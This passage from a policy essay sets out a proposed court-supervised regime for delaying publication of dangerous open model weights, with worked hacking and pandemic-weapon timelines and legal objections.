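6. For hacking, the court can extend a hold twice. For pandemic weapons there is no limit, but the court schedules a new hearing every year without waiting for anyone to ask, and the hold continues until the judge rules.
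7. When a hold ends, the developer gives 30 days' public notice before publishing. The government can still go to court during that time if it has missed a date by accident.

Sixty days looks like enough time for the first decision. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had 7 days with a version of GPT-4.5 and about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5. Testing open weights takes longer because testers also have to retrain the model as an attacker would, but developers could do some of that work before applying.

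A hold can end early if defences are ready. For example, a developer applies on 1 February 2027 to publish a model that is good at exploiting known software flaws. The reviewer refuses on 1 April and sets the target from the earlier hacking criterion, which is that 95% of listed flaws are fixed on time for two quarters in a row. Defenders meet the target from April to September. In August the reviewer decides that 98% would be safer, but the new figure applies only to later models. CISA publishes the data for the second of those quarters on 30 November. The hold then ends, the developer gives notice, and it may publish on 30 December.

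If CISA's staff had been too busy to publish the data, the hold would have expired on 1 April 2028, and the developer could have published the weights on 1 May without anyone declaring society ready. CISA's failure to publish could have added at most four months to the delay.

Suppose that a large group of utilities never repairs its systems, and the share of flaws repaired stays at 80%. The government applies to the court by 1 February 2028, and the judge extends the hold to April 2029 and later to April 2030. No third extension is available, so the developer may publish on 1 May 2030 with a fifth of the flaws still unrepaired. Some people would probably get hurt. But the government would have had three years to make repairs compulsory, and other developers would very likely have published something as capable by then, which would have ended the hold sooner.

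The weights of a model that could help people make pandemic weapons might stay private for good, even if the government had to prove its case to a judge again every year. The government would keep winning for as long as vaccines and protective equipment fell short, and the yearly review couldn't make anyone build a vaccine factory. But the judge would have to look at the evidence each time and could end the restriction if the danger had passed.

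The automatic hearing matters because officials sometimes forget. If the hold lapsed whenever they missed both the application and the 30 days' notice, and the chance of that were 2% a year, the chance of an accidental release within 20 years would be 33%. That may be tolerable for an ageing hacking model, but it is far too high for a pandemic weapon. Letting the hold continue until the judge rules prevents such accidental releases but allows a slow court to prolong the wait. If judges treated weights as speech, they might find that this open-ended extension violates the *Freedman* requirement of a short, fixed period, and the government would have to rely on something like the hydrogen bomb case to defend it.
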